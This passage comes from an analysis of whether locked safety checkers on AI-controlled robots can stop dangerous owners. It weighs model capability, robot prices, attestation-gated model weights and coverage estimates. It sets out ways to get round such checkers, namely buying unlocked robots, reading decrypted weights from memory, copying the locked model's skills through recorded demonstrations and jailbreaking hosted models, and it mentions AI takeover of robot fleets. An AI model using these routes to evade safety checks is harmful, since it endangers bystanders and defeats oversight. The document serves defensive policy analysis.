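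*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) found an even wider gap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 85.8% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, completed 10.0%. "Flash" usually means a smaller, faster version, so a larger open model might do better. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 54.6%, so these results go out of date quickly. Open models may reach today's closed scores before long, but closed models will probably have improved by then too.

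The first step of the argument therefore holds for simple or rehearsed tasks but is weak for difficult new ones. Many harmful tasks are simple. Even the bombing in RoboGuard's tests took only a few commands from a short menu. GPT-4o, released in 2024, could plan it, and many current open models probably can too.

### The computer

The second step has the strongest evidence. Jetson Thor has been on general sale since August 2025 (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). It has 128 GB of memory and uses at most 130 watts, so a mobile robot can carry it. Praxis-1's 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at two bytes each, leaving more than half the memory free. Runway confirms that the model runs on Thor. The developer kit comes without a plan checker, and its owner can leave secure boot off.

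Smaller models need much less hardware. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that produces actions 32 times a second on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, using under 1 GB of its memory. The model succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that is easier than the RoboARC puzzles.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, suggests giving robots only the processing power their jobs require. This would make a robot less useful to someone who hijacks it remotely, but would hardly hinder its owner, who could run a VLA on a gaming laptop or a remote server, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

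### The body

Prices for robot bodies have fallen quickly. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that Unitree had cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,350 (*Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026). The lower price is for the AIR version. The standard R1 still costs 39,900 yuan, and the EDU version, for teaching and research, is priced on request (王, *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元*, 2026). Unitree also sells a seven-axis arm from 9,900 yuan, about $1,440 (TechNode, *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900*, 2026), and a larger humanoid, the G1+, for $14,000 (Тітаренко, *Unitree G1+*).

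A cheap robot may still restrict what its owner can control. Xinhua reports that the R1 supports development and customisation, but it isn't clear which versions let owners control individual joints. On the Go1 robot dog, Unitree reserved that control for the expensive version until owners got around the restriction.

Some robots have no maker's lock. The SO-101, a small arm that Nguyen and colleagues used, is an open design, so anyone can print the parts, buy the motors and assemble it. No company can make a checker compulsory on it. But an arm this small can't lift much or hit anyone very hard.

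A humanoid is stronger, but open models can't yet control one well. None of the VLAs that Nguyen and colleagues tested on Unitree's G1 completed any of the five tasks, even after fine-tuning. On average they met 13–23% of the criteria for progress. Unitree's report of 64 tasks on real robots suggests otherwise, although its new model wasn't tested on those five tasks.

This failure is only limited reassurance, because the same experiment showed that the G1's body could do the tasks under human control. To collect the demonstrations, people controlled the robot remotely with a virtual reality headset and recorded 100 good examples of each task. Someone who intends harm may be willing to control the robot himself, and would then need neither a planner nor a VLA.

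An attacker who controls a robot through a headset can't leave it alone or run many robots at once. A model that could replace the human operator would make attacks easier to repeat, so better open models still matter.

The third step therefore holds for wheeled robots and for arms doing rehearsed tasks, but it holds for humanoids mainly when a person is operating them.

### When buying is cheaper than breaking

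An owner who wants a robot without a checker can choose the cheaper of two routes:

cost = min(R/n + c, S + Q)

The first is the average cost of unlocking a robot, calculated as before. The second is the price S of a substitute robot plus the value Q of whatever the owner loses by using it.

Q may be close to zero for someone who wants to drive an object to a particular place. If a $4,350 humanoid or a cheaper wheeled robot can do the job, he won't pay a laboratory $12,000 to extract a key from a locked robot. A maker who raised the cost of unlocking from $5,000 to $12,000 would therefore gain no protection against him.

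A strong lock still matters for a factory with 50 locked industrial arms. Replacing them would mean buying and installing 50 new arms and retraining staff, so unlocking the existing ones may be the only attractive way to avoid the safety checks. The same applies to machines with few substitutes. For example, a small humanoid could not replace the autonomous wheel loader that Physical Intelligence describes, which the company Actor runs with nobody inside to fill dump trucks at a commercial site.

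Some owners can also run an unlocked robot with a closed model. The three closed models that Nguyen and colleagues tested were available over the internet. The owner would still have to get past the model's refusals, and the company running it could notice and close the account. But no checker on the robot would examine the model's output.

### Weights that come only with the checker

A maker can increase Q, the owner's loss from leaving the locked system, by tying its best model to the checker. It stores the model's weights on the robot in encrypted form and releases the key only if the robot has started with the approved software. The process could work like this:

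1. The maker encrypts the weights, W, with a random key, K, and sends the robot only the encrypted file, E_K(W).
2. The robot starts up and records the hashes of the checker, its rules and the software that routes commands through it.
3. The robot sends an attestation report that includes a public key whose private half stays in the secure world.
4. The maker's server verifies the report and confirms that nobody has reported the robot stolen or its identity key extracted.
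5. The server encrypts K with the robot's public key and sends it. Only that robot's secure world can decrypt it.
6. The secure world uses K to decrypt the weights into memory that Linux can't read, and the model starts.
7. When the robot shuts down, the decrypted weights and K disappear from memory.

If the owner deletes a safety rule, the hash changes at the next start-up and the server withholds K. The robot might still move under an open model if its motors accept the commands, but it can no longer use the better model. A robot that often works offline could seal K in its TPM after the server first releases it.

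The design needs both parts. If the server released K to any robot with a valid certificate, without checking the hashes, the owner could remove the checker and keep the model. If the approved software let Linux send the model's output straight to the motors, the checker would be installed but unable to block unsafe commands.

Step 6 is the hardest on a Jetson, because the model has to share the graphics processor with software that runs under Linux. Thor can divide its graphics processor into parts, but Maheshwari presents this mainly as a way to reserve capacity for urgent work, and a reserved share won't necessarily keep weights secret from someone with administrator rights. A dedicated processor like Tesla's avoids the sharing, but the key still has to reach it safely.

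### Why one copy is enough

Each robot can receive K in a different encrypted message, but every robot ends up with the same weights. An owner who reads the decrypted weights from memory has an ordinary file that he can copy to a computer with no checker, no fuses and no connection to the maker's server. Anyone he sends the file to can do the same.

Leaking the file is much worse than losing a key unique to one robot, because the file works anywhere without a server's approval. The maker could give each robot a slightly different version to help trace a leak, but finding the culprit wouldn't retrieve the copies.

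In the earlier example, extracting a unique key from each of 10,000 robots cost $12,010 per robot. At the same prices, extracting the weights once would cost $112,000, or an average of $11.20 per person if 10,000 people then downloaded the file. Unique keys don't help, because the attacker needs to defeat only one.

New versions limit the damage from a leak. If the maker releases a better model six months later under a new key, the leaked copy still works but is outdated. Secrecy also loses value whenever an open model catches up. Runway introduced Praxis-1 in September 2026 and published its weights two months later, so any rival that had kept a model of similar quality secret would have had little left to protect.

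An owner may be able to copy some of the model's skill without access to its weights. He could have the locked robot do a permitted task 100 times, record its camera images and joint movements, and fine-tune an open model on the recordings. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, 100 human demonstrations were enough for π0.5 to do well on many tasks. This would copy only movements that the checker allows, but those movements could also serve a forbidden task, since carrying a box looks much the same whatever is in it.

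Hosting avoids these problems because the weights never reach the robot. Physical Intelligence's customers upload their data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and receive actions over the network. A host could require attestation before every session and immediately stop serving any robot that failed it. But hosting makes the robot depend on a network connection. Physical Intelligence reports network difficulties at some early sites, and a robot can't rely on a distant server to react when someone steps in front of it. A maker might therefore keep the best planner on a server and put a weaker model on the robot for fast movements.

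Either way, the threat of losing the better model matters only to owners who need it. A company whose robots assemble unfamiliar parts would lose a lot by switching from GPT-6.2 Astra to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the switch would hardly affect someone who just wants a robot to block a doorway.

### A million robots

An example shows how a lock can cover most robots and still miss most of the dangerous owners. All the figures are illustrative.

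Suppose that people own a million robots. Makers sold 900,000 of them with a locked checker and 100,000 without one. Owners later unlock 5% of the locked robots, which is at the top of the range for modified Xbox 360s. That leaves 855,000 robots with a working checker:

coverage = 0.90 × (1 − 0.05) = 85.5%

Suppose that 20 of the million owners intend serious harm, and that 16 of them plan ahead and get a robot without a working checker, either by buying a model that never had one or by using a published unlock. The other four use whatever robot they already own. The expected number with a working checker is 4 × 0.855, or about 3.4 of the 20. That is 17%, compared with 85.5% of all robots.

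The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Coverage of all robots | Coverage of the 20 owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 17% |
| Nobody unlocks a locked robot | 90% | 18% |
| Makers lock 99% of robots instead of 90% | 94% | 19% |
| Only 8 of the 20 choose their robot, instead of 16 | 85.5% | 51% |

A perfect lock raises coverage of the dangerous owners by only one percentage point, because those who plan ahead use the 100,000 unlocked robots. Even locking 99% of all robots leaves 16 people with 10,000 unlocked ones to choose from. Coverage depends far more on how many dangerous owners seek out an unlocked robot than on how many robots are locked.

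This is the strongest argument that locks are pointless. A maker could spend millions on chips and enclosures, inconvenience hobbyists and repair shops, and hardly affect the people who worry the public most. A law requiring locks on all new robots would have the same problem. Vermeer and colleagues warn that malicious actors could build robots that ignore a ban, and that it might be hard to extend inspections to so many machines.

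### Owners who don't choose their robot

The other 999,980 owners in the example didn't choose a robot for its lack of a checker, and most will never think about whether it has one. Suppose that each year one robot in 500 receives a careless instruction that would injure someone, and a working checker stops half of these accidents. Without checkers, the million robots would cause 2,000 accidents a year, and the checkers would prevent 2,000 × 0.855 × 0.5 = 855 of them. At the same success rate, they would stop one or two of the 20 planned attacks.

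A checker could prevent many of these accidents without a lock, since most owners wouldn't remove it. The lock matters for owners who would otherwise switch the checker off after a few annoying refusals, forget about it, and have an accident a year later. It also matters when the person giving orders isn't the one who would unlock the robot. A guest, a child or an angry employee may be able to talk to a robot but lack the time or skill to modify it.

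Some people who intend harm don't plan ahead either. The four in the example might act in anger, with the robot already in the house. A prompt jailbreak takes minutes, but buying a substitute or soldering a circuit takes days, and some of them may change their minds in that time.

Thieves have less choice than buyers, because someone who steals a delivery robot from the street gets whatever protection it has. The thief can open the robot as an owner could, but the maker can refuse to release the model's key once somebody reports the theft.

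Remote hijacking is the strongest reason to keep the lock, because in that case the owner also wants it to work. Vermeer and colleagues consider the hijacking of many robots at once among the most serious dangers, and recommend designing security in from the start. Their worst case involves future AI systems that could take over robots at scale. A remote attacker can't solder a modchip to each robot. If he took over Linux on all million robots in the example, an isolated checker with control of the motors would still limit what 855,000 of them could do.

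That would leave 145,000 hijacked robots without a checker, which is still a disaster. A lock also offers no protection if the attacker has the maker's signing key or if the maker sends out the malicious update. Vermeer and colleagues raise the possibility that Chinese suppliers could send such an update, but any company that can update a large fleet could do the same.

A badly designed checker can undermine these benefits by driving customers to buy unlocked robots. If frequent refusals reduced the locked share from 90% to 60%, and owners later unlocked 5% of those, coverage would fall to 57% and the checkers would prevent 570 accidents instead of 855. A stronger lock would make this worse if owners who could no longer switch off an irritating checker bought their next robot from a maker that didn't include one.
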